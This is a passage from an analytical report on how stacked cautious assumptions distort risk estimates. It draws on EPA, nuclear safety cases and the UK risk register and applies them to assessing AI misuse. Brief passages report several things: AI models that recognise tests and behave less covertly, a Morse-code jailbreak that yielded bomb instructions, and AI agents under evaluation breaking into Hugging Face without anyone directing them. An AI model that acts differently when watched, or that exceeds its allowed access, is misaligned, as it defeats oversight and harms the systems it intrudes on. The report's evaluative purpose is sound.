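Suppose three routes have success rates of 5, 10 and 30 percent. An attacker who chose at random would succeed 15 percent of the time, so assuming the easiest route doubles the estimate. For an attacker who always finds the easiest route, the assumption is correct, and averaging the three routes would underestimate the risk by half. If half of all attackers find the easiest route and the rest choose at random, the average success rate is 22.5 percent, and the assumption overstates it by a third.

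Attackers who can investigate before committing themselves may do better still. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who can afford only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of working and attack B has a 60 percent chance. Without further information, the attacker picks B and succeeds 60 percent of the time. Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. If it would, they use it. If not, they fall back on A, and their overall chance of success is

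0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

This is higher than the success rate of either attack alone. An assessor who used the 60 percent figure for the "easiest route" would be too optimistic, although the assumption sounds like a worst case. Guarding only against B, the obvious choice, can also be a mistake. With Brown and Cox's figures, it would save an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the same budget between the two attacks would save 576,000.

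Assuming that the attacker already knows the best route raises the estimate of total risk, but it can hide the uplift a model provides by helping the attacker choose. In the three-route example, an attacker who picks at random has a 15 percent chance of success. Advice that led this attacker to the best route would raise the chance to 30 percent, even if the model helped with nothing else. An assessor who assumed that the attacker already knew the best route would put that uplift at zero.

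### How attackers have chosen in practice

Some evidence is consistent with attackers looking for weak points. A Russian espionage group described by Anthropic wanted information from people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. It attacked organisations directly, and also broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels and redirected the guests' traffic to its own servers. Less selective criminals scanned the internet for systems their owners had failed to update, then broke into whatever they found.

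Attackers also switch routes when one closes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and used other AI models, so one refusal probably did little to hinder it. An assessor who counted the refusal as stopping the campaign would have made the estimate too low. Simply multiplying separate probabilities leaves out this switching between routes.

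An attacker looking for an easy route may not choose AI. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) identifies four things that encourage attackers to adopt an AI tool: lower costs, the ability to attack more victims at once, ease of use, and a better chance of getting past defences. AI-written phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, seemed to offer most of these. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another group's count fell suddenly that year, when a service offering free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails probably hadn't been limiting phishing.

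They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, because only the most gullible people reply. If so, researchers who test how convincing a model's emails are may be measuring the wrong thing. The phishing totals are only indirect evidence, because they would stay flat if scammers replaced human writers with AI and sent the same number of emails. The totals also predate the 2026 reports of AI running large parts of an attack.

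Lukošiūtė and Swanda also give an example from image recognition. Since 2013, researchers have published thousands of papers on subtle changes to pictures that fool image-recognition systems, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical methods in those papers to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, such as wearing a mask. An assessor who modelled the most sophisticated method would have described an attacker unlike most people who try to fool cameras.

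Habit also affects which route an attacker takes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the attackers it banned kept adding AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. Someone who improves a familiar method may never discover an easier one, so for that person it is cautious to assume the easiest route.

A wealthy group can still lack skill and choose its route badly. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money and recruited trained scientists. Yet it worked on biological weapons for years, and its attempts to use them caused no known deaths. The sarin attack killed more than a dozen people, a small fraction of the deaths an assessor might have feared from a group with that budget and staff. The group had qualified people but lacked the practical skill,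 and the judgement to choose a route it could complete. An assessor who inferred expert skill from the group's wealth, and then a good choice of route from that skill, would have overestimated the group at both steps.

We can't tell from one group or from the developers' reports how often wealthy attackers choose badly. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that malicious users try to stay hidden, so the cases that come to light are a biased sample. Developers may miss the careful attackers and those who gave up early.

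The assumption that attackers take the easiest route is probably most realistic for criminals attacking computer networks, who can easily try many targets and quickly find out what works. Someone making a biological weapon gets far fewer attempts and may not learn for months that a route has failed. The reviewer should therefore treat the easiest route as close to a best estimate for network attacks, but as a cautious assumption for biological weapons unless the AI model can give good advice on which route to take.

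Even for criminals, the easiest route may not lead to the greatest harm. People who break into whatever is unprotected will often end up in unimportant systems. If so, ease and damage are negatively correlated, and the highest values of both occur together less often than the independence formula implies. If each pair of three inputs had a correlation of −0.25, an estimate that stacked their 95th percentiles would be too low in only about one in 36,000 cases, compared with one in 460 if the inputs were independent. But ease and damage sometimes coincide. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report broke into a single software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The reviewer should check whether ease and damage coincide in the systems being assessed before deciding that it is too extreme to assume high values of both.

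## Checking what the assessment leaves out

The calculations in the last two sections measure the caution only in the factors an assessment includes. If the assessor left out a factor that would have raised the estimate, a stack that looks several times too high may be about right, or even too low.

Finkel used this argument to defend EPA's cancer estimates. He pointed out that engineers often build in a margin of safety against failures they haven't yet identified. He accepted that critics had some reason to object to this, because factors that may not exist could be used to justify any amount of caution. He therefore concentrated on factors that assessors knew about but omitted because they were hard to measure.

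### Factors missing from cancer estimates

Assessors usually counted only direct exposure, such as breathing polluted air or drinking polluted water. But if tap water contains a chemical that evaporates easily, someone may take in more of it by breathing during a hot shower than by drinking the water. Dioxin may reach people mainly through vegetables and milk, so an assessor who overlooks milk may underestimate both the dose and the number of people who receive it. Assessors also tended to assume that the population around a waste site would stay the same for about 70 years, even if more people were likely to move in.

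Finkel thought the most important omission might be that some people are much more susceptible to carcinogens than others. Assessors used a single potency value for everyone. In a preliminary study of lung and colorectal cancer, he had found it plausible that 5 percent of people were about 25 times more susceptible than the average person, and another 5 percent about 25 times less.

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that an assessor who allows for sensitive people should count the less sensitive ones too. That is fair, but counting both still raises the average risk above the typical person's. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 for a typical person, 25 in 100,000 for a more susceptible person and 0.04 in 100,000 for a less susceptible one, the average of the last two is about 12.5 in 100,000. Across a whole population with this much variability, the average risk is about seven times the typical person's.

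How much caution is offset by leaving out differences in human susceptibility depends on how susceptible laboratory rodents are compared with people, which nobody knew. If rodents resemble the typical person, the omission makes the estimate about seven times too low on average. If rodents are more susceptible than 95 percent of people, the estimate is nearly four times too high on average, though still at least four times too low for the most susceptible 1 percent. EPA used data from the most sensitive animals mainly to protect sensitive people, so its estimates may already have partly accounted for these differences.

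### Steps that were less cautious than they looked

Some steps that critics counted as cautious were not. The straight-line dose-response curve could underestimate the risk from vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer in people, even though critics often described the curve as the most cautious plausible choice. Bailar and colleagues, whose work Finkel cites, drew one line using animals that had breathed 2,500 or 6,000 parts per million and another using groups that had breathed no more than 200. The high-dose line gave a potency nine times lower than the low-dose line.

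Enzymes in the body convert vinyl chloride into a more dangerous substance, but only at a limited rate. At very high doses they reach that limit, and additional vinyl chloride adds little risk. A straight line drawn from those doses down to zero is therefore too shallow, and it underestimates the risk at low doses. This error would more than cancel the effect of doubling three other inputs.

Bailar and colleagues found that curves of this shape fitted the animal data better than a straight line in a significant number of cases. But five years later, in the National Academies appendix on "plausible conservatism", Finkel accepted such curves only for certain chemicals.

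Better data on a smelter in Tacoma, Washington, changed two parts of EPA's risk assessment in opposite directions. EPA cut its estimate of arsenic emissions from the main stacks to about a quarter of the earlier figure, but found that leaks from valves and other equipment were about twice what it had estimated. Because the leaks were much closer to the ground, where people would breathe them in, the two corrections tended to balance. A reviewer who had checked only the stacks would have concluded that EPA had greatly exaggerated the danger.

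### The dispute over the 100-fold safety factor

Regulators usually treat chemicals that don't cause cancer differently. They take the highest dose at which a study found no harm in animals and divide it by 100 to get a safe dose for people. The 100 combines a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals with another 10 for differences between people. This looks like two worst cases stacked together, and many people have assumed it is. The European Commission's scientific committees also suggested that the margin makes harm from mixtures of chemicals unlikely.

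Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, reject both ideas. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the arbitrary factor of 100 in the 1950s, partly to cover the possibility that chemicals in food might reinforce one another. By the early 1980s, regulators had assigned the whole factor to its other two purposes, leaving nothing for mixtures. If 100 chemicals each harmed 1 person in 10,000 independently, together they would harm about 1 in 100.

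Later scientists also considered the total when they set the parts of the factor. When the toxicologist Renwick divided each 10 into smaller factors in 1993, he admitted that his limited data could justify using the full animal-to-human 10 for differences in how bodies absorb and remove a chemical alone. He still chose values that multiplied to 100, partly because this would avoid a "cataclysmic re-evaluation" of every toxic substance.

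Martin and colleagues calculated that 15 to 20 percent of chemicals would need a factor above 100 when the safe dose comes from rat studies. Other analyses of rodent data put the share from under 5 percent to nearly 40 percent, depending on the distributions used. But Martin and colleagues' figures also imply that the typical chemical needs a factor of only about 15 to 22. A factor of 100 is therefore several times larger than necessary for the typical chemical and too small for a substantial minority, so both sides of the dispute can cite the same calculation.

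Their calculation uses data on cancer drugs to compare animals with people, and data on mostly healthy adults to estimate how people differ from each other. They concluded that nobody can prove whether the factor is too high or too low overall.

The starting dose can also be less safe than it sounds. A study with few animals may miss a real effect, which makes its "no harm" dose higher than a large study's would be. In some cases, the effect at that dose could have been as large as 25 percent.

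### Why general caution is a poor substitute

These cases show that a stack of cautious inputs may overstate the total risk less than the calculations suggest, but not that the caution will roughly match whatever is missing. Finkel called it "intellectually unsatisfying" to reach a correct answer through flawed calculations. He still thought anyone who wanted to remove a cautious assumption should have to show that doing so wouldn't make the whole estimate less accurate.

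The two errors are usually unrelated. Suppose an assessor overstates the risks of two chemicals eightfold but omits a factor that would have doubled the first risk and raised the second 50-fold. The first estimate is four times too high and the second is about six times too low, but readers couldn't tell this from the estimates. Nichols and Zeckhauser called upper-bound assumptions "a badly flawed strategy" for providing a margin of safety, because they give the most protection where assessors exaggerate most, which may not be where the danger is greatest.

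In the National Academies appendix, Finkel argued that adding a standard safety margin to central estimates would produce haphazard decisions, some much too cautious and others not cautious enough. Relying on whatever caution happens to be in an estimate to cover its omissions has the same problem. Finkel also conceded that surprises could lower a risk, for instance if people turned out to be more resistant to a pollutant than assessors had thought.

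Other members of the committee replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They wanted assessors to avoid "unidentified bias" in either direction, and thought that arguing over which cautious assumption to use was a poor substitute for research. In their example, formaldehyde, researchers measured how much of the chemical reached the relevant tissue, first in rats and then in monkeys, and the upper bound on the cancer risk at 1 part per million fell nearly 50-fold, from 1.6 in 100 to 3.3 in 10,000.

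If officials had been relying on the original margin to protect unusually susceptible people, they would have lost most of that protection without anyone deciding to remove it. But the measurements were still worth using. Under Finkel's burden of proof, assessors might be unable to use good data on one input until someone had answered a harder question about another. A better solution is to list susceptibility separately, so that assessors still consider it when the other inputs change.

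Finkel's worry has some basis if, as he believed, researchers had put much more effort into theories that would lower risk estimates than into theories that would raise them. Estimates would then tend to fall over time even if the omissions stayed just as serious.

### What tests of AI models can miss

A test shows that a model can do at least what it did. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can't show the most a model could do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

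This problem is called under-elicitation. A 14-fold difference is again more than enough to cancel three doublings elsewhere in an assessment. But that figure comes from an old model, and the effect can be much smaller, as with gpt-oss, whose hacking scores barely rose with extra effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities made without describing the elicitation is really a claim about the test setup.

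An assessor of misuse needs to find only everything that attackers could get a model to do, not everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that testers could in principle manage this, especially if they have a version of the model without safety training and attackers don't. Testers would lose that advantage if someone stole the model or the developer published it.

Attackers can also use tools that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25 percent for explaining how it allows for such improvements. The developer had said it considered the "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem", which is sensible but leaves out tools released later. A developer that controls access to its model can test it again when better tools appear and add restrictions if necessary. It can't add restrictions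 to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the omission is more serious for open-weight models.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that models' written reasoning often showed they were aware of being tested, and that this awareness made them less likely to act covertly. The study was about deception, so we can't infer from it how much skill a model might hide in a test of biology or hacking. Barnett and Thiergart discuss further training as a way to bring out hidden skills, but point out that testers can't train a model on examples of attacks nobody has thought of.

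If a model can tell when it is being tested, a misuse estimate based on those tests could be too low or too high. The model might refuse more requests during tests than in ordinary use, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are, or it might cooperate more readily because a request looks like an exercise, which would make them look weaker.

Developers discover some problems after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a model that consistently provided bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. But reviewers shouldn't assume that every gap in testing hides a danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that narrow or unrealistic tests can also overstate how well a model would perform in practice, and that such tests create uncertainty but don't prove that a hidden capability exists.

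### Harm that the scenario doesn't include

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). No human was trying to misuse them.

An assessment of misuse would have missed this, however cautious its inputs were. It multiplies the probabilities of a chain of events that starts with somebody who wants to cause harm. In this case nobody did, so the first probability was zero and so was the product. A route to harm that the assessment leaves out adds to the total risk instead of multiplying it, so the assessor has to estimate it separately.

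A developer could reasonably cover such incidents in another assessment. That assessment would need different evidence because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains, a system's ability to complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt it. It would also need a higher standard of elicitation because, according to Barnett and Thiergart, an AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out. The omission becomes a problem when readers take a low estimate of misuse to mean that the model is unlikely to cause harm at all.

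### Many weak attackers

Assuming the strongest possible attacker can also make the estimate too low, because that attacker may account for only a small part of the risk. Suppose 10 strong attackers each have a 20 percent chance of success, and 5,000 weak ones each have a 0.1 percent chance. (These figures are invented.)

10 × 0.2 = 2 expected successes

5,000 × 0.001 = 5 expected successes

A strong attacker is 200 times as likely to succeed as a weak one, but an assessor who counted only the 10 strong attackers would miss five of the seven expected successes. Doubling the strong attackers' chance of success as a precaution would raise the estimate from two to four, which is still too low. Setting their chance at 70 percent would give the correct total of seven, but the developer might then focus on stopping those 10 people when most of the successes would come from less skilled attackers.

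No single attacker can do more than the strongest one, so if the strongest has no chance of succeeding, we can rule out the rest. But small chances add up when there are many attackers. If nobody's chance exceeds 0.1 percent, 5,010 attackers could still produce about five successes. Applying the strong attackers' 20 percent to everyone, however, would predict about 1,000 successes, more than 140 times the correct figure. The assessor needs a rough number of attackers of each type and a success rate for each type.

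The assessor should also consider how much damage each type of attacker would do. If a strong attacker's success caused ten times as much damage as a weak attacker's, the strong group would account for 80 percent of the expected damage. Strong attackers may well matter most for biological weapons, where one success could be a catastrophe. In fraud or ordinary hacking, the weak attackers are more likely to account for most of the damage.

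### Recording each omission

A reviewer should name each omission, say whether including it would raise or lower the estimate, and give a plausible size for the change. The table does this for the omissions discussed here.

| Omission | Effect of including it | Plausible size | How to find out more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation than the testers tried | Raises the estimate | From almost nothing to 14-fold in the two examples above | Keep adding effort and see whether scores still rise |
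| Tools that appear after testing | Raises it | Unknown, but more serious for open-weight models | Test an older model again with newer tools |
| The model recognises the test | Raises or lowers it | Unknown | Run the same task in more and less realistic settings |
| Harm without a human misuser | Raises total risk, but not misuse risk | Needs its own estimate | Assess what the model does when nobody asks for harm |
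| Weaker attackers | Raises it | 3.5-fold in the invented example | Estimate their number and success rate |

Where the size is unknown, the assessor should not leave some other input too high to make up for it.

Suppose an assessment puts the chance of a successful attack at 8 in 1,000, and the reviewer finds that its cautious inputs make this eight times too high. Correcting only those inputs would give 1 in 1,000. But if better elicitation could multiply an attacker's chance of success by anything from 1 to 14, the range is 1 to 14 in 1,000. The original figure falls inside that range only by luck. The developer can also see from the range that more elicitation work could change the estimate a great deal, which neither single figure shows.

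## Reducing the number of worst-case assumptions

A reviewer who finds an assessment too cautious can often correct it without building a full probability model. The simplest correction is to keep only the most influential inputs at high values and set the rest to their averages. EPA has used versions of this rule for decades, and the British nuclear industry recommends a similar one.

### EPA's high-end rule

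Superfund assessors estimate the risk from the "reasonable maximum exposure", which EPA defines as the highest exposure it reasonably expects at a site. When EPA issued the Superfund regulations in 1990, it said this estimate should be "conservative but within a realistic range of exposure". Assessors calculate the exposure by multiplying together the mixture of average and high inputs that Hembra described to Congress.

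EPA's *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992) made this a general method. They define the "high end" as anything above the 90th percentile of the exposed population, up to the most exposed person. An assessor who has some information about the inputs but none about the resulting doses can aim for that range by setting one or more of the inputs that most affect the result at or near the top of their ranges and leaving the others at their means. The guidelines warn that setting every input to its maximum will almost always give an estimate that is much too conservative. EPA replaced the 1992 document with its *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* in 2019.

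The 1992 guidelines also require that the combination of values could occur in the real population. A house painter might breathe strong fumes or paint for many hours, but if the fumes are strong enough, the painter will probably stop early. An assessor who combines the strongest fumes with the longest day may therefore describe an exposure that no one has.

The formula for a stack's percentile shows how much the rule helps. The table covers three independent lognormal inputs, each set at either its 95th percentile or its median. In the right-hand column, one input has a spread (σ) of 2 and the other two have spreads of 0.5, and the assessor raises the widest input to its 95th percentile first.

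| Inputs at their 95th percentile | Result if the spreads are equal | Result if one spread is four times the others |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83rd percentile | 94th |
| Two | 97th | 97th |
| Three | 99.8th | 99th |

When one of the three inputs varies much more than the others, raising it alone brings the result close to the true 95th percentile, about 18 percent below it, while raising all three overshoots it fourfold. When the inputs vary equally, the result is too low with one raised and slightly too high with two.

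EPA's rule uses means, which give a higher result than medians. The 1992 guidelines note that the mean exposure is often at or above the 75th percentile. If an assessor sets one of three equally variable inputs at its 95th percentile and the other two at their means, the result is at about the 88th percentile when each input's 95th percentile is twice its median, and about the 96th when it is ten times its median. An assessor who uses medians instead of means may therefore miss the high end.

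### What excess caution cost nuclear sites

The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) is a guide to writing safety cases, the documents in which British nuclear operators argue that a site is safe. It recommends setting about two inputs near their 95th percentiles and the rest at their means. With three equally variable inputs, this still puts the result at the 98th or 99th percentile, but is a great improvement on setting every input high.

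The Forum lists four symptoms of an overcautious safety case:

- It is larger, more complicated and more expensive than expected.
- It finds many shortfalls at a site when a similar or more dangerous site has few or none.
- It demands far more safety measures than such a site needs.
- The people who own or rely on it don't believe it.

The Forum acknowledges that each symptom can have other causes. For example, a site might have more shortfalls than its neighbour because it is in worse condition.

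The guide's main argument is that too much caution can make people less safe. Extra equipment needs maintenance, which exposes workers to radiation. A complicated safety case can also delay the dismantling of a dangerous building. At one site, packages needed to be moved out of a store for security. Assessors based their analysis on the most radioactive package and concluded that only a robot could do the work. When they looked at the whole range of packages, they found that people could do it safely, and much sooner.

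In another case, a site overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed a system to lock the door whenever fuel was there. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened. The system worked, but the radiation was too weak to trigger it or to be a concern.

The guide also describes how a cautious answer to one question can affect the rest of an assessment. Specialists had four weeks to find out whether stored material would overheat and leak if the ventilation failed, and they replied that they couldn't prove it wouldn't. The safety team assumed it would. After several more weeks of analysis, the site seemed to need another fan, a separate electricity supply, a generator and strict new instructions. Nobody had yet asked the specialists how they reached their answer. When someone did, it emerged that they had ignored heat escaping by conduction and assumed nobody would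 ever restart the ventilation. A more detailed analysis showed that no leak could reasonably occur.

The specialists' answer was much like OpenAI's "cannot rule out". Someone should check which assumptions produced such a finding before anyone bases expensive permanent safeguards on it.

### Attaching a likelihood to the worst case

The 2026 edition of the British government's National Risk Register covers 95 threats and hazards, from floods to cyberattacks. For each it describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Earlier instructions to the officials responsible, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), called for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on evidence.

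This definition doesn't specify a percentile, so officials could disagree about what is plausible. The government uses panels of experts from industry, charities and universities to challenge each scenario. More usefully, it estimates each scenario's likelihood separately from its impact. In the register's scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill, and the government estimates the likelihood at 5 to 25 percent. Readers can see that the scenario is severe and that the government doesn't regard it as the expected outcome.

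An AI developer could do the same for a severe attacker, even if it could only choose between broad bands such as "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" for the chance that such a person attempts an attack within two years. The register uses a two-year period for deliberate threats and a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, because malicious threats can change much faster.

### Writing matched attacker profiles

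To follow EPA's rule about realistic combinations, an assessor could describe whole attackers instead of choosing the money, skill and elicitation separately. For a cyber assessment, a severe profile might be three experienced intruders who have $50,000 for computing, buy stolen passwords, and have built their own software for running a model over long periods. A typical profile might be one person with general computing skills, $500 and a free tool from the internet. The assessor should be able to explain why the parts of each profile go together. A profile could combine the first group's software with the second person's budget, since people share software, but the assessor would need to explain how that person got it.

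A wealthy group can lack skill, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons show, so such groups may need a separate profile. The assessor can stop adding profiles when another one wouldn't change the decision.

Very unusual attackers also need a separate profile. The Safety Directors Forum gives the example of 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste with a mean activity of 0.3 units. The 99th percentile was 3.4, and the most active consignment contained 29, almost a hundred times the mean. Assuming 29 for every consignment would make the safety case absurd, but using the mean would hide the dangerous ones. The Forum suggests treating the top 1 percent as a separate case with its own precautions, and taking account of the 1 percent chance that a given container belongs to it. Similarly, an assessor worried about a state intelligence agency should estimate how often such an agency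 would attempt the attack, rather than assume that every criminal has its resources.

Estimating the risk with both the typical and severe attacker profiles shows how much the result depends on the choice of attacker. EPA makes a similar comparison for people who work on contaminated land. It assumes that a typical worker stays in the job for 6.6 years and a high-end worker for 25, so the high-end worker's exposure lasts almost four times as long. Officials see both estimates but base Superfund decisions on the high-end one.

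Even a "typical" case can contain a stack of cautious assumptions that nobody has noticed. One British nuclear operator routinely calculated a worst case and a best estimate, which differed by a factor of about 200 for radiation inside the body. When the operator reviewed its best estimate, it found so many cautious assumptions that it judged the estimate conservative enough already. An AI developer's typical profile would have the same flaw if, for instance, it left out defenders because the tests had none.

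### Relaxing one assumption at a time

EPA's air pollution office starts with a worst-case estimate and relaxes the assumptions step by step, beginning with those for which it has the best alternative information. If it knows where people live, for example, it calculates the pollution at their homes instead of at the most polluted spot. It stops once the estimate falls below the level of concern, since further work wouldn't change the decision.

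As of 2004, the office hadn't relaxed the assumption that people spend 70 years outdoors near the plant, 24 hours a day. This assumption may add less conservatism than it seems to. People who move house may move close to a similar plant, and EPA staff cite measurements showing that, for many pollutants from outside, long-term average levels are about the same indoors as outdoors. For those pollutants, assuming that nobody goes indoors adds almost no conservatism. Changing one assumption at a time is a better way to find out how much each one matters than judging by how extreme it sounds.

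The specimen table applies this to an invented cyber assessment with the two attackers described above. Neither could complete the attack without the model, so the uplift equals the attacker's chance of success with it. The developer worries about any model that would give the severe attacker a 20 percent chance of success. To leave a margin, it adds safeguards if the estimate is above 10 percent.

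| Case | Attacker gets into the network | Model completes the attack | Defenders fail to stop it | Chance of success | Add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input at its worst | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% | Yes |
| Severe profile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% | Yes |
| Severe, but without stolen passwords | 20% | 60% | 50% | 6% | No |
| Severe, but with less computing and simpler software | 50% | 45% | 50% | 11% | Yes |
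| Severe, but worse at avoiding alarms | 50% | 60% | 40% | 12% | Yes |
| The last two changes together | 50% | 45% | 40% | 9% | No |
| Typical profile | 20% | 45% | 40% | 3.6% | No |

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of success under the worst-case stack is four times that under the severe profile and about 17 times that under the typical profile.

The stolen passwords matter most because without them the same group falls below the developer's limit. A smaller computing budget or less skill at avoiding alarms would not change the decision. The developer should therefore find out how often groups like this obtain working passwords before it does more elicitation. The safeguards are justified if such groups usually obtain them. If they rarely do, the profile describes an unusual group, and the developer should say so when it gives the profile's likelihood.

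The sixth row changes two inputs together because changing one at a time can miss their combined effect. Reduced computing and poorer stealth each leave the result above 10 percent, but together they lower it to 9 percent. An assessor who tested them only separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The combination is also realistic, since a group with simpler software may well set off more alarms. When two inputs depend on each other, the assessor should relax them together as well as separately.

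A real table would need a few more lines. For each input, the assessor should give the evidence and state whether the decision would change if the input were wrong by a factor of two.

### Keeping the safety margin in one place

In this example, the margin is the gap between 10 and 20 percent. The inputs in the severe profile describe a severe attacker, with no extra margin added. If the developer had compared the worst-case figure of 60 percent with its 10 percent limit, it would have added a second, fourfold margin that isn't in its policy. The total margin would have been eightfold, but readers would have known about only a factor of two.

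A hidden margin also makes it easy to count the same caution twice. The Safety Directors Forum describes safety cases in which staff answered a series of unexpected problems by pointing to the same cautious assumption each time. Each answer may have been reasonable, but together the problems could use up the whole margin, leaving the case too optimistic. If an AI developer states a twofold margin and later discovers that better software makes its model 1.5 times as likely to succeed, it can see that a factor of about 1.3 remains to cover the next problem.

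EPA's pesticide office adjusts its margin for the quality of the data. EPA staff report that the office may regulate at about the 70th or 80th percentile of estimated exposure when the data clearly overstate exposure, and at up to the 99.9th when the data are close to reality. Someone who saw only the percentiles might think the office cared less about the people covered by the lower one. AI tests could need a similar adjustment, since a test without defenders overstates an attacker's chances and a test with weak elicitation understates them. The developer would have to publish the reason along with the adjustment.

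### What these methods can't settle

Someone still has to decide which inputs to keep high. EPA's rule refers to the "most sensitive" ones, but an assessor who knows little about the inputs may pick the wrong ones. In the earlier example with one wide input and two narrow ones, raising only one narrow input to its 95th percentile would put the result at the 65th percentile, and raising both narrow inputs would put it at the 78th. Either assessment would look cautious because it used a 95th-percentile input, but its result would be too low for at least a fifth of cases.

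Without distributions, nobody knows which percentile the result is at. EPA acknowledged in its 1992 guidelines that no formula can guarantee a high-end estimate when data are sparse. Even a well-studied input can be at different percentiles for different groups. EPA's standard assumption of 30 years in one home is at about the 80th percentile for farmers but above the 95th for renters in cities. Burmaster and Harris's complaint about Superfund, that assessors overshot their target percentile, could therefore apply to these simpler methods too. The assessor can only say that the severe profile is meant to be severe, and give reasons.

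The people who relax the assumptions may also want a particular answer. A developer that needs to release a model before a competitor has an obvious reason to call some assumptions unrealistic and leave others alone. Small changes are enough, because leniency compounds just as caution does. Lowering any one of the severe profile's three inputs by 15 percent would be hard to criticize, but if the developer in the table lowered all three by that much, the chance of success would fall from 15 to about 9 percent, and the model would no longer need safeguards.

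This can happen to careful people who follow the nuclear guide. It recommends that an assessor whose estimate is just above a regulatory threshold look intensively for excessive caution to remove. If the estimate is just below the threshold and the calculation is demonstrably conservative, the guide recommends leaving it alone. That saves effort, but the assessor then rechecks estimates above the threshold and may not recheck those below it. Some estimates will end up below the threshold because the assessor corrected only the errors that made them too high.

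The guide also describes a case of wishful thinking. A safety case author knew that a building had had two fires in ten years, but argued that new precautions would prevent another and assumed a rate of one fire in 10,000 years. The past rate was one every five years, so the author was assuming that the precautions would make fires 2,000 times less frequent.

An outside reviewer can best detect selective relaxation by checking the attacker profiles against a dated copy from before the tests. If the severe attacker had $50,000 in March and $5,000 in June, after the model had done well, the developer needs to explain what it learned about attackers to justify the change. If there is no earlier copy, the reviewer can compare the assessment with the one for the developer's previous model. Honest revisions should raise some inputs and lower others, so a long run of changes that all favor the developer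 is suspicious. It isn't proof, because attackers' resources might really have shrunk, but the developer should be able to show evidence that they did.

The reviewer should also restore the old values one at a time. Usually the conclusion won't change. If restoring a single value would require the developer to add safeguards, the case for release depends on that change, and the reviewer should ask for evidence as strong as the developer would demand before making the value more pessimistic. EPA's air office relaxes the best-documented assumptions first. If a developer instead drops a poorly documented assumption and keeps others it could easily have checked, it probably chose that assumption for some reason other than the quality of the evidence.

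Finally, the reviewer can compare estimates across several models. If many fall just below the limit and few just above it, the developer may be adjusting its inputs until a model passes. But with only a handful of models, this pattern could easily be chance. A more reliable check is for the reviewer to write a severe profile without seeing the developer's, run the same calculation, and publish both estimates.

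## Replacing upper bounds with probability distributions

An estimate based on a severe attacker profile is probably high, but readers can't tell how likely it is to be too low. To find out, the assessor can give each input a probability distribution, run a Monte Carlo simulation and see where the estimate falls among the results.

### A worked simulation

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average yearly loss from one kind of attack:

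yearly loss = attempts a year × chance of success × damage per success

The table gives invented figures for three independent lognormal inputs. As before, σ is the standard deviation of an input's logarithm.

| Input | Median | σ | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 1 | 5.2% |
| Damage per success | $10 million | 1.5 | $118 million |

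In each round of the simulation, the computer draws a random number from a standard bell curve for each input. It multiplies the number by σ, raises e to that power, and multiplies the answer by the median. If the three random numbers are 0.5, −1 and 0.8, there are 1.65 attempts a year, each has a 0.37 percent chance of success, and each success costs $33 million. The yearly loss in that round is about $0.2 million. After many rounds, the results settle close to these values:

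| Estimate of yearly loss | Amount | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.1 million | 50th |
| Mean | $0.84 million | 85th |
| 95th percentile | $3.0 million | 95th |
| Three stacked 95th percentiles | $31.6 million | 99.7th |

The stacked estimate is more than ten times the 95th percentile and 38 times the mean. A safeguard that stopped every attack for $5 million a year would look cheap compared with the stacked estimate, but it would cost about six times the expected loss.

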